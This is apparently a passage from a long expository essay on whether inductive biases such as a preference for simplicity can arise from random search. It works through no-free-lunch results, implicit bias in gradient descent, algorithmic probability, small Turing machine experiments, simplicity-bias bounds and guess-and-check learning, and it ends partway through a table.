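# Whether Inductive Biases Can Arise from Random Search Without Being Written as Rules

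## What an inductive bias is, and what it means for one to be unwritten

In machine learning and the philosophy of induction, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another when both fit the data seen so far. A learner is anything that uses cases it has met to make predictions about cases it has not, such as a statistical procedure, a neural network or an animal. A hypothesis is a guess about the pattern that gives an answer for every case. "Bias" does not imply unfairness here, and an inductive bias can be helpful or harmful depending on the problem.

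The best-known inductive bias is the preference for simple hypotheses, often called Occam's razor. A designer can write this preference into a learner as a rule. It is less obvious whether it can also arise from random search without anyone writing it. Random search produces candidates without regard to whether they will succeed, then uses a test to select which to keep. Biological evolution works roughly this way, and nobody wrote a preference for simplicity into it.

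Gordon and desJardins (1995) give a simple example of a bias in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. A learner sees a small blue cube that stays where someone puts it on a table, and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations, but they predict different things about a small blue sphere. The learner has to attend to shape rather than colour to predict correctly that the sphere will roll off, but nothing in the first two observations favours shape.

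The usual definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the different meanings of the word, sets out his argument. Consistency with the examples cannot decide between generalisations that all agree with them. The most cautious generalisation only repeats the examples, so it predicts nothing about new cases. Any prediction about a new case must therefore have some source besides agreement with the old ones. Hume and Goodman had reasoned similarly about induction in general. The review rightly adds that this proves bias necessary only in the very limited sense that the learner selects among conclusions the data alone leave open.

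Mitchell's later textbook defines inductive bias in terms of logic, as the set of assumptions that would turn a learner's guesses into deductions. The forum post *Inductive Bias* illustrates this with swans. After seeing one white swan, a learner can only guess that the next will be white. If it also assumes that all swans are the same colour, it can deduce that the next will be white. This definition works well when someone has written the assumptions down. If nobody has, an observer has to reconstruct them from the learner's behaviour, and they may not be simple to state.

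### Eight bits, six of them known

Take all the strings of eight bits, from 00000000 to 11111111. There are 2⁸ = 256 of them. Suppose a learner treats them all as equally likely, and someone now reveals the first six bits: 010101. Of the 256 strings, 252 clash with what the learner has seen. Four remain:

01010100, 01010101, 01010110, 01010111

This learner has no reason to prefer any of the four, though most people would bet on the second. Each started with probability 1/256, and the data hasn't made any of them more likely than the others, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives each 1/4. The learner now has six of the bits, but the last two are still equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, as they were before it saw any data.

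A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the learner sees the data, and its posterior is its probability afterward. If each hypothesis either fits the data or does not, the learner gets the posterior by removing the hypotheses that do not fit and scaling up the rest in proportion. A flat prior therefore gives a flat posterior over the remaining hypotheses, however much data the learner sees.

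*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the same case with breakfast. A bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so an eight-bit string can record which kinds are tasty. Once a learner has seen whether six of the kinds are tasty, four of the 256 possible strings remain. Whatever it guesses about the other two kinds, it is right about both in one of the four strings, right about only one in two of them, and wrong about both in one. Every learner therefore has an average error of one half on the two unseen kinds.

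*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers the general case of functions that assign one of *k* values to each of *n* inputs. Once a learner has seen the values at *m* inputs, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions still fit. For any unseen input and any value, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of the fitting functions assign that value to that input, a share of 1/*k*. With *n* = 8, *k* = 2 and *m* = 6, the fitting functions are the four strings, two for each value of the seventh bit.

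Their own example is larger, with 19 inputs and 19 possible values. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The obvious hypothesis, *f*(*x*) = *x*, gives 0. But *x* + (*x*−4)(*x*−8)(*x*−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0.

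Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original ones for learning in the early 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) states that all learning algorithms perform equally on unseen cases under a uniform distribution over problems. Cross-validation, a standard practice, holds back some data and chooses the algorithm that predicts it best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert concludes, though most scientists would find it absurd, that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it, when wins are counted over all possible target functions and weighted by their size.

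Wolpert calls the uniform distribution a tool and denies that he is advocating it, so we should not read it as a description of the world. On his account, an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is actually used on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that treating all possibilities as equally likely assumes from the outset that learning is impossible. George Boole had made the same point in 1854 about a bag of balls. If each ball is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the rest, then drawing balls and putting them back does not change our expectations about the balls still unseen.

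A flat prior is therefore a strong assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker statement that doesn't need it. For any learner that is a fixed function from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This seems to be the part of the no-free-lunch results that survives criticism, and it is enough to show that every such learner has a bias. Whether anything can justify one bias over another is a harder question.

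### Restrictions and preferences

A learner can escape from the flat posterior in two ways, and the eight-bit case shows both.

A learner can exclude most of the 256 eight-bit strings. Suppose it admits only those that repeat a two-bit block: 00000000, 01010101, 10101010 and 11111111. The first two bits then determine the rest. This bias is a restriction, because the learner cannot express some hypotheses at all. Alternatively, the bias can be a preference, where the learner admits all 256 strings but gives 01010101 ten times the prior weight of each other string. After the bits 010101, that string has a posterior probability of 10/13, or about 77 per cent, and the other three strings that fit have 1/13 each.

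The difference matters when the guess is wrong. If the seventh bit is 1, the restricted learner has no hypothesis left, while the learner with the preference still has the two strings that fit. The preference is still a disadvantage in this case. If the true string is 01010110, the learner with the preference gave it a probability of only 1/13 before seeing that bit, while the flat learner gave it 1/4. Averaged over the four possible endings, the probability given to the true string is 1/4 for both, which is a small example of the no-free-lunch result.

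Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) show the same division in two classic learning algorithms. Candidate-elimination keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples, but its language can express only some hypotheses, and all of its bias comes from that limit. ID3 builds decision trees, which are branching series of questions. These trees can express any hypothesis, and all of ID3's bias comes from searching simple trees before complex ones. ArtInt, an online AI textbook, describes a learner that predicts which articles a person will read. If the learner can state its hypotheses only as conditions that must all hold together, that restriction alone can determine its prediction for a kind of article that was not in its training examples.

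Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, regards restrictions as unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and recommends large hypothesis spaces with what he calls soft inductive biases, meaning preferences. Large neural networks do seem to work mainly by preference. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics about what language models can teach linguists, claims that the soft constraints inside a large network's hypothesis space do more to determine its biases than the hard limits of that space. Some of those critics doubt that the contrast between soft and hard makes sense. In terms of probability, a restriction is just an extreme preference that gives some hypotheses a prior of zero, but no amount of data can then raise their probability above zero.

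### Written and unwritten biases

A bias is explicit when the designer writes it into the learning procedure, where anyone who reads the instructions can find it. For example, a designer who wants the learner to prefer short hypotheses may add a penalty for length, so that the learner minimises its error on the training data plus some measure of the hypothesis's length. Or the designer may have the learner try short hypotheses first and stop at one that fits.

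An implicit bias is one that shows in a procedure's results without being written in its instructions. The standard example comes from gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and gradient descent changes them in repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a model has just two weights, its output is their sum, and its only training example has the correct output 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), each step raises both weights by the same amount, because both affect the output equally, and the weights converge to (1, 1). Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares, even though no instruction called for small weights.

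Zhang and colleagues proved a general form of this in 2017, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. In linear models with at least as many weights as examples, gradient descent settles on the perfect fit with the smallest weights in this sense. The result depends on the starting point, however. If the two-weight model starts at (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5), which fits just as well but is not the smallest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes this dependence in its definition, which attributes the preference to the training algorithm, the starting point, the way the weights describe the function, and the path of training, with no penalty needed in the objective. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call such a bias implicit because it is "a by-product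 rather than an explicitly enforced property".

There is good evidence that biases of this sort account for much of how well large networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe two findings from a 2017 study by Zhang and colleagues. In the first, ordinary networks fitted an image dataset almost perfectly even after its labels were replaced with random ones, so limits on what the networks can fit explain little of their success. In the second, the experimenters switched off the usual written devices for keeping networks simple, and accuracy on new, properly labelled images fell only slightly. The remaining explanation is a preference that nobody wrote down. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports the common belief that this preference comes from gradient-based training, since most solutions that fit the training data generalise badly and training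 tends to find ones that generalise well. However, the preference might already be present in the networks before training starts.

An unwritten bias can still be measured. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to measure how much bias a task requires by how improbable it is, on a logarithmic scale, that a randomly drawn hypothesis reaches a given error. For the four surviving strings, a random pick is right with probability 1/4, so the learner needs two bits of bias, one for each bit it has not seen. This measure does not show where the bias comes from, so the paper instead uses trained models to estimate the parameters of specific hidden preferences that theorists have proposed.

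### Random over what

A random procedure is not fully specified until we say what is chosen at random. We can generate a random eight-bit string by tossing a coin eight times and writing down the results. We can also toss the coin to write a computer program, run the program, and take what it prints. Both procedures are random and neither includes a rule about simplicity, but they may produce the same string with different probabilities.

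The coin tosses in the second procedure produce a code, which may be a program, a genome or a set of network weights. The encoding is the fixed rule that turns a code into an output, such as the machine that runs the program, the development that turns a genome into an organism, or the architecture that turns weights into a function. Several codes can give the same output. If three of the four two-bit codes produce A and the fourth produces B, then drawing codes uniformly gives A three times in four, though nobody wrote a preference for A. Whether actual encodings are lopsided in this way, and whether they are biased towards simple outputs, is an empirical question for each encoding.

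Drawing outputs uniformly, by contrast, does not help with unseen cases. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an investigator who draws functions uniformly from those that fit the training data, checks each on some further cases, and draws again until one passes. The function that passes is still no better than chance on cases that were not used to choose it. They make the same point about evolution with an infinite population in which each creature computes some function from 19 inputs to 19 values. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its output equals the input. If the population began as a uniform sample of all functions, one creature in 6,859 is alive after three different inputs, and each survivor's chance of surviving a new input on the fourth day is still 1 in 19. Ebtekar and colleagues do not think that real populations begin this way, because functions that simple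 molecular machinery can compute should turn up more often than the rest.

An unwritten bias could therefore come from the encoding. It could also come from selection, the test that discards candidates. A test of fit alone treats the four surviving strings alike, but selection in the world often depends on other things as well. For example, an organism that does the same job with less food leaves more offspring, so selection ranks it above others that do the job equally well.

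The bias may also come from an earlier process that shaped the learner. Evolution gives an animal inborn inclinations, and an engineer picks an algorithm because it did well on past problems. Gordon and desJardins describe these cases as layered searches, with a search among hypotheses at the bottom, a search among biases above it, and sometimes a third search on top. But the earlier process must itself have started with a bias. Gordon and desJardins remark that a system which changes its bias "is itself just another bias", and Ebtekar and colleagues prove the corresponding no-free-lunch result by treating each whole problem as a single observation. For example, if a learner starts by treating every possible sequence of eight-bit strings as equally likely, then after seeing a thousand complete strings it will still consider all 256 possibilities for the next one equally likely.

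## Why random programs mostly produce simple outputs

If a monkey types 0s and 1s at random, every sequence of a hundred digits, including a hundred 1s, has the same probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Suppose instead that a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program. The monkey can then produce a hundred 1s by typing a short program that means "print 1 a hundred times", and a short program is much easier to type by accident than a long one. A sequence without any pattern doesn't become more likely in this way, because a program that prints it has to contain it more or less digit by digit.

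### Counting the free bits

Suppose the monkey types *L* random bits, and the computer reads them from the left until it has a complete program. If a program is complete after *l* bits, the remaining *L* − *l* bits can take any values without affecting it. So 2^(*L*−*l*) of the 2^*L* possible codes run this program, and its probability is 2^(*L*−*l*)/2^*L* = 2^(−*l*). With *L* = 20, a 5-bit program is run by 32,768 of the 1,048,576 codes, or one in 32, while a 15-bit program is run by 32 codes, or one in 32,768.

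Every code is equally likely, but short programs turn up more often because they leave more bits free, so more codes encode the same program. This bias toward short programs arises without an explicit penalty for length.

The argument requires that no complete program is the beginning of another, since otherwise the computer could not tell where to stop reading. Programs with this property are called prefix-free. Many real programming systems lack it, but they often have instructions that act like unread bits. For example, an instruction that changes a value the program never uses again can vary without affecting the output. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) drew a billion random programs of 5 to 20 instructions and removed such ineffective instructions to find each program's real length.

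The eight-bit strings from the previous section can show the whole effect. Suppose each code is nine random bits. If the first bit is 0, the computer prints the next two bits four times and ignores the other six. If the first bit is 1, it prints the remaining eight bits unchanged.

The string 01010101 comes from every code that begins with 001, and there are 2⁶ = 64 of these. It also comes from the code 101010101, which spells it out. Its probability is therefore 65/512, or about 12.7 per cent. The string 01101110 does not repeat a pair, so only the code 101101110 prints it, and its probability is 1/512. The counts for all 256 strings add up to the 512 codes, so the probabilities sum to one:

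| Output | Number of strings | Codes for each string | Codes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair printed four times | 4 | 65 | 260 |
| Any other string | 252 | 1 | 252 |
| All strings | 256 | | 512 |

Each string would have a probability of 1/256 at the typewriter. The computer makes each of the four repetitive strings 32.5 times as likely and each of the others half as likely.

As a group, however, the four repetitive strings are only slightly more likely than the other 252, because 260 codes produce the four and 252 produce the rest. Complex strings are so numerous that they can make up a large share of the output even when each is rare. It is therefore safe to say that a given simple string is more likely than a given complex one, but much less safe to say that most outputs are simple.

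### Algorithmic probability and the coding theorem

Someone gave the nine-bit computer an instruction for repeating pairs, so the example cannot show that other computers have a similar bias. For a more general result, we can use a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. Ray Solomonoff considered what such a machine does with random programs in the 1960s. The algorithmic probability of a string *x*, written *m*(*x*), is the probability that the machine prints *x* and halts when its input comes from tossing a fair coin. By the counting argument, each program *p* contributes 2 to the power of minus its length:

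*m*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over all programs *p* that print *x*

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes this as combining two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and *m*(*x*), the probability that a random program prints *x*, is above zero for every string because some program prints it. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, which get the highest probabilities.

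The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. That program contributes 2^(−*K*(*x*)) to the sum, so *m*(*x*) is at least that large. On the nine-bit computer, the shortest program for 01010101 has three bits, so the string's probability is at least 1/8, or 64/512. The one extra code that prints it brings the total to 65/512.

It is less obvious that a string with no short program must be rare. It might have so many long programs that their probabilities add up to something large. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that this cannot happen, and his result is known as the coding theorem:

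−log₂ *m*(*x*) = *K*(*x*) + O(1)

The O(1) stands for an error that stays below some fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

An example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose 2²⁰ different programs, each 40 bits long, all print *x*. Together they give *x* a probability of 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰. Probabilities cannot sum to more than one, so at most 2²⁰ strings can have a probability that high, and a 20-bit number can pick out *x* from a list of them. A fixed program can generate this list by running all possible programs side by side and adding a string whenever its total probability so far reaches 2⁻²⁰. So *x* has a description of 20 bits plus the length of the fixed program, which makes it fairly simple. Levin's full proof numbers the strings more carefully so that one fixed program works for every level of probability.

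The constant in "up to a constant" is the length of that fixed program. Adding a constant to the complexity multiplies the probability by a factor, so an error of 10 bits can change a probability about a thousandfold. Such an error matters little when the complexities of million-bit strings differ by hundreds of thousands of bits, but for eight-bit strings it could be larger than all the differences in complexity between them. Changing the universal machine adds another constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

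There is also no general way to compute *K*(*x*) or *m*(*x*). To confirm that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for *x*, we would have to know what every shorter program prints. Some of those programs may still be running after a billion steps, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt. Any program that is still running might also print *x* later and add to the sum for *m*(*x*). Longer runs can only raise the estimate of *m*(*x*) and lower the estimate of *K*(*x*), but we can't tell in general how far either estimate is from the true value.

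### Running every small machine

The obstacle disappears for small enough machines. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, worked out what every Turing machine with four states and two symbols prints. Such a machine moves a head along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table. The entry gives a symbol to write and either a direction to move and a new state, or an instruction to halt. The output is the content of the cells the head visited.

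The table has eight entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can hold any of 18 instructions: 16 that continue (two symbols, two directions and four states) and two that halt. This gives 18⁸ = 11,019,960,576 machines. Earlier researchers had shown that a machine of this size, started on a blank tape, halts within 107 steps or never, so Delahaye and Zenil could stop each run at 107 steps without missing any machine that halts. The computation took about nine days on a laptop, and about 27 per cent of the machines halted.

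All of these codes have the same length, and Delahaye and Zenil counted each machine equally, without weighting it by 2^(−*l*). Some outputs were still far more common than others. Among the machines that halted, 20.5 per cent printed 0 and another 20.5 per cent printed 1. For each of the four two-bit strings, the figure was 10.2 per cent. Only 1.9 per cent printed 000, 0.25 per cent printed 0000, and 0.028 per cent printed 00000.

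Unused table entries act as the free bits here. A machine that halts at its first step uses one entry, which can write either symbol, and the other seven entries can hold anything. This gives 2 × 18⁷ = 1,224,440,064 machines, exactly the number that Delahaye and Zenil report for the outputs 0 and 1. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* says that nobody could have anticipated the sorting of strings by length without running the experiment. But the count of unused entries predicts at least the top of the list, so theory may predict more than the review suggests.

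The eight-bit learner depends on a preference for simple strings among those of equal length, which a preference for short strings does not establish. The experiment shows both preferences, though the one for simplicity is weaker. Delahaye and Zenil's complexity values imply that 0000000 appears about twelve times as often as 0001011. In their runs of three-state machines, shorter strings are more frequent than longer ones, except that the alternating seven-bit strings 0101010 and 1010101 are more frequent than four of the six-bit strings.

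Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, extended the method to machines with five states, of which they counted 26,559,922,791,424. Nobody then knew the longest a five-state machine could run before halting, so they stopped every run at 500 steps and accepted an inexact result. To check how much this cutoff missed, they ran a sample of about 12 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. The full set of machines printed 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to eleven bits.

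In these experiments, a string is simple if a very small machine can produce it easily. The resulting ranking of the 128 seven-bit strings mostly agrees with intuition. The two constant strings are the most frequent, followed by those with a single odd digit at one end, such as 0000001, and then by the two alternating strings. The least frequent are 0001011, 0010111 and their mirror images. One exception is 1100011, which reads the same in both directions and which most people would call orderly, but which is rarer than 0110010.

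The four-state and five-state frequencies are very similar, with an *r*² of 99.2 per cent for strings of three to eight bits. Soler-Toscano and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust, and they regard the overlap between the two sets of machines as negligible. The overlap seems larger than that, because in about a fifth of all five-state machines, or (18/22)⁸, no entry for the first four states leads to the fifth. These machines behave exactly like four-state machines, so some of the agreement was unavoidable.

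Suppose a string is equally likely, before we look at it, to have come from a tossed coin or a random five-state machine. We can then use Bayes' rule, and how often each source produces that string, to calculate the probability that it came from the coin. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) lists this probability for some twelve-bit strings. It is 1.7 per cent for twelve 0s, 9.7 per cent for 010101010101 and 97.5 per cent for 110100011100.

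### Longer random programs

Results from small machines don't settle whether the unevenness disappears as random programs get longer. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli studied this in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through variation and selection. They found that as random programs get longer, the share computing each function approaches a fixed value.

A computer with a single bit of memory shows how random programs can mostly produce simple outputs. The memory starts with an input *x*, and each instruction, with equal probability, either flips the bit or sets it to 0. A program's result depends on *x* only if none of its instructions sets the bit to 0. With ten instructions, that is true of one program in 1,024. The others ignore the input and always give 0 if the number of flips after the last "set to 0" is even, or 1 if it is odd. As programs get longer, the share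 that always gives 0 approaches 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is 2/3, and the share that always gives 1 approaches 1/3. These shares are almost identical for programs of 20 instructions and programs of 2,000.

Longer programs on this computer don't produce more varied outputs. Nearly all of them compute one of the two constant functions, because the second instruction destroys information by setting the bit to 0. If that instruction left the bit alone, no program would compute a constant, and half would return *x* and half its opposite. The share of programs computing each function may settle in both cases, but the instruction set determines the final shares.

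### A bound for ordinary encodings

Most encodings outside computer science cannot run arbitrary programs. A set of equations that turns parameters into a curve, for example, always gives an answer and never gets stuck in a loop. The coding theorem does not cover such encodings, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that does:

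*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that a random code produces the output *x*, and *K*(*x*) is now an estimate of the complexity of *x*. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the encoding but not on *x*. The highest possible value of *P*(*x*) falls exponentially as *K*(*x*) rises.

The derivation resembles the argument for Levin's theorem. Anyone who knows the encoding can apply it to every code and count how often each output occurs. A standard method then gives each output a label about −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits long, so frequent outputs get short labels. An output with probability 1/1,000 gets a label of about eleven bits. The encoding and the label together identify the output. If an output takes 60 bits to describe and the encoding takes only 10, the label must supply about 50 bits, so the output's probability cannot be much above 2⁻⁵⁰.

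This reasoning requires the encoding to be simple, because a complex encoding could supply the missing information and make a complex output common. There must also be many outputs, and many more codes than outputs, since probabilities cannot vary much if each output has only one or two codes. Dingle and colleagues also exclude linear encodings, which cannot favour any output.

Their last condition comes from how they estimate complexity. They use Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns in a string, so a repetitive string gets a low value. But compression cannot detect every kind of simplicity. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compressor cannot distinguish them from random digits. The result therefore does not cover encodings that produce many outputs of this sort.

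Calculating the bound takes little information about the encoding. Dingle and colleagues estimate *a* by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the largest complexity among them, and they take *b* to be about zero unless a small sample suggests another value. In a model of financial trading with 40-bit strings as outputs, *a* was 0.60, so ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound on a string's probability by a factor of 2⁶, or 64.

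They tested the bound on several unrelated systems, including the folding of RNA molecules. One was a model of the daily biological clock with nine equations and fifteen adjustable parameters. They gave each parameter one of eight values, drew a million random combinations, and recorded each resulting curve as 50 bits, with 1 where the curve was rising or level and 0 where it was falling. The probability of a curve dropped steeply with its complexity, and 2 per cent of the possible outputs accounted for half of all the codes. Most of the randomly generated outputs had probabilities within a factor of ten to a hundred of the predicted ceiling. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other systems where researchers have since reported the pattern, including protein structures and deep neural networks.

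Another test by Dingle and colleagues shows why the encoding has to be simple for simple outputs to be favoured. They filled a table of 32 rows and 32 columns with random choices of 1 and −1, multiplied it by a code of 32 bits, and turned each of the 32 resulting numbers into a 0 if it was negative and a 1 otherwise. More than half of the codes produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, yet these favoured outputs were no simpler than the rest. Describing such a table takes 1,024 bits and describing an output takes only 32, so the table can hold more than enough information to favour arbitrary outputs. They then built tables in which every row was a shifted copy of the first. A bias towards simple outputs appeared only when the first row was simple.

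The logistic map, a formula often used to model population growth, is an example that can be checked by hand. It repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*). Let the code consist of a starting value drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and a value of *r* drawn evenly between 0 and 4. The output has a 1 for each number that is at least one half and a 0 for each smaller number. Since *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than 1/4, every number after the first is at most *r*/4. If *r* is below 2, these numbers are all below one half, so the output is either all 0s or a 1 followed by 0s, depending on the starting value. Half of all draws have *r* below 2, so each of these two strings has a probability of at least 1/4, however long it is. If coin tosses chose the digits instead, any given string of 25 digits would have a probability of about 1 in 34 million.

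### Simple outputs that are rare

The bound gives only an upper limit on a string's probability. On a universal machine, every simple string is common because the machine can run the string's shortest program, which random typing produces with probability 2^(−*K*(*x*)). An ordinary encoding may be unable to run that program, so a string that is simple to describe can still be difficult for that encoding to produce.

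Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple outputs that rarely occur in nearly every encoding they considered. In one dataset, they recorded World Bank economic time series as 16-bit strings, with a 1 for each value above the series' average. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s is common, since any steadily growing quantity produces it. A string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle has the same estimated complexity but is about a thousand times rarer, because it requires a sudden collapse followed by an immediate recovery.

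The logistic map also has simple but rare outputs if *r* is fixed at 4 and only the starting value is random. Every string of ten digits can then occur, and none is much more than one and a half times as likely as the average. But the string of ten 0s is about 400 times rarer than the average, because it requires a starting value below about 2.4 millionths. Only the range of codes differs from the earlier case, in which the same formula produced strings of 0s at least a quarter of the time.

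Alaskandarani and Dingle also examined a finite-state transducer, a very limited computer that reads its input bit by bit and has no memory beyond a fixed number of internal states. Among its 30-bit output strings, the most frequent at each level of complexity followed the ceiling, but every level also included strings with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁸. The transducer was also biased in a way unrelated to simplicity. Among strings of equal estimated complexity, those with more 1s tended to be rarer.

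To measure how much these exceptions matter, they took 10,000 pairs of outputs and guessed each time that the less complex one was more probable. Random guessing would be right half the time. For the transducer, their guess was right 79 per cent of the time when they generated the pairs from random codes, but only 63 per cent when they picked the pairs evenly from the list of possible outputs. The difference arises because random codes seldom produce the rare outputs, while an even draw from the list often includes them.

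Random codes seldom produce simple outputs far below the ceiling. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that such outputs come from unusually simple codes, which are scarce. For example, fewer than one in 500 codes of *n* bits has a description ten bits shorter than itself. Outputs ten bits below the ceiling therefore have a very small combined probability, apart from the usual unknown constant. Even if there are many such outputs, they make little difference when codes are drawn at random, though they matter more for predicting the probability of one particular simple output.

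### Why the bound does not prove a bias

An encoding with no bias also satisfies the bound. With Dingle and colleagues' estimate of *a*, and *b* at zero, the bound is 1/*N* for the most complex output, where *N* is the number of possible outputs, and higher for every simpler output. An unbiased encoding gives each output a probability of exactly 1/*N*, so none of them exceeds the bound. In the biological clock model, the fact that no output is far above the bound is therefore very little evidence of a bias. The evidence is that the probabilities of its simple outputs come close to the bound.

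The conditions also do not guarantee that a bias will appear. For example, an encoding could take a code of 20 random bits, print the first eight and ignore the other twelve. Every eight-bit string then has exactly 4,096 codes. The conditions exclude this encoding because it is linear, but it becomes nonlinear if it also flips the first printed bit whenever the ninth and tenth bits of the code are both 1. Each string still has 4,096 codes, so the encoding is not biased toward simple strings, even though it is simple and nonlinear and has far more codes than outputs. The same construction works for strings of any length.

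Alaskandarani and Dingle therefore treat strong unevenness among the outputs as a separate prerequisite for simplicity bias, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* states that which systems will show the bias is still unknown. The eight-bit examples suggest that redundancy favours simple outputs only when they leave more bits of the code free than complex outputs do. In the flat encoding, every string leaves the same number of bits free. On the nine-bit computer, the code that repeats a pair leaves six bits free, while the code that spells out a string leaves none.

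## How selection turns a bias in generation into a bias in learning

On the nine-bit computer from the previous section, random codes print 01010101 sixty-five times as often as any string that does not repeat a pair. A learner can use the same computer to predict how a sequence continues. It draws a code at random, runs it, and compares the output with the bits seen so far, repeating this until it finds a code whose output matches them. Researchers call this procedure guess-and-check. It tests only whether a code fits the observed bits and has no rule that favors simplicity.

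Suppose the first six bits are again 010101. Of the 512 possible codes, 68 print a string that begins this way, and the learner is equally likely to stop at any of them:

| String | Codes | Probability with random codes | Probability with uniform strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01010101 | 65 | 65/68 | 1/4 |
| 01010100 | 1 | 1/68 | 1/4 |
| 01010110 | 1 | 1/68 | 1/4 |
| 01010111 | 1 | 1/68 | 1/4 |

The learner now continues the pattern about 96 per cent of the time. It also finishes after 7.5 guesses on average instead of 64, because a larger share of the codes fit.

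The same reasoning works for any encoding. Let *P*(*h*) be the probability that a single guess produces the hypothesis *h*, and let *q* be the total probability of all the hypotheses that fit. The learner returns a fitting hypothesis *h* on guess *t* if the first *t* − 1 guesses fail and the next one produces *h*. This happens with probability (1 − *q*)^(*t*−1) *P*(*h*). Summing over all *t* gives *P*(*h*)/*q*, which is the posterior probability of *h* when *P* is the prior. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats guess-and-check as a way of drawing from the posterior.

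Because a test of fit leaves the ratios between the surviving hypotheses as they were, the preference comes entirely from the encoding.

Selection still changes how much the preference matters. Strings that do not repeat a pair make up 49 per cent of the output before any data, and the same share of what remains after the bits 01, but only 19 per cent after 0101 and 4 per cent after 010101. Each further bit of the pattern removes about half of the remaining complex strings but none of the codes for 01010101. A bias that is barely visible in the overall output can therefore produce a confident prediction.

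The learner has no such confidence about patterns its encoding does not favour. If the first six bits are 011011, four strings fit and each has a single code, so all four have the same posterior probability. This computer has no short code for repeating three bits, so the learner does not favour 01101101, which keeps repeating 011 and is the string most people would bet on.

### How many examples guess-and-check needs

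Let *p* be the probability that a single guess matches the target, meaning that it gives the right answer in every possible case. Finding a match takes 1/*p* guesses on average. But the learner may stop earlier, at a hypothesis that fits the training data by luck and is wrong elsewhere.

A hypothesis that is wrong in a tenth of all cases passes one random example with probability 0.9, and 100 of them with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The learner makes roughly 1/*p* guesses, so the chance that any bad guess passes all 100 is at most about 1/*p* times this figure. Halving *p* doubles the number of guesses, and about seven extra examples offset this, since 0.9⁷ is a little under one half. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the learner as choosing from an effective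 class of about 1/*p* hypotheses, however many the encoding can express.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove an exact version. Suppose *p* is less than 1/2 and δ is less than 1/5. The hypothesis that guess-and-check returns has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples *N* satisfies

*N* > [ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

The term with δ allows for bad luck, both in the examples and in the number of guesses. For an error rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives:

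| Probability *p* that a guess matches the target | Average number of guesses to match it | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | about 1 million | 250 |
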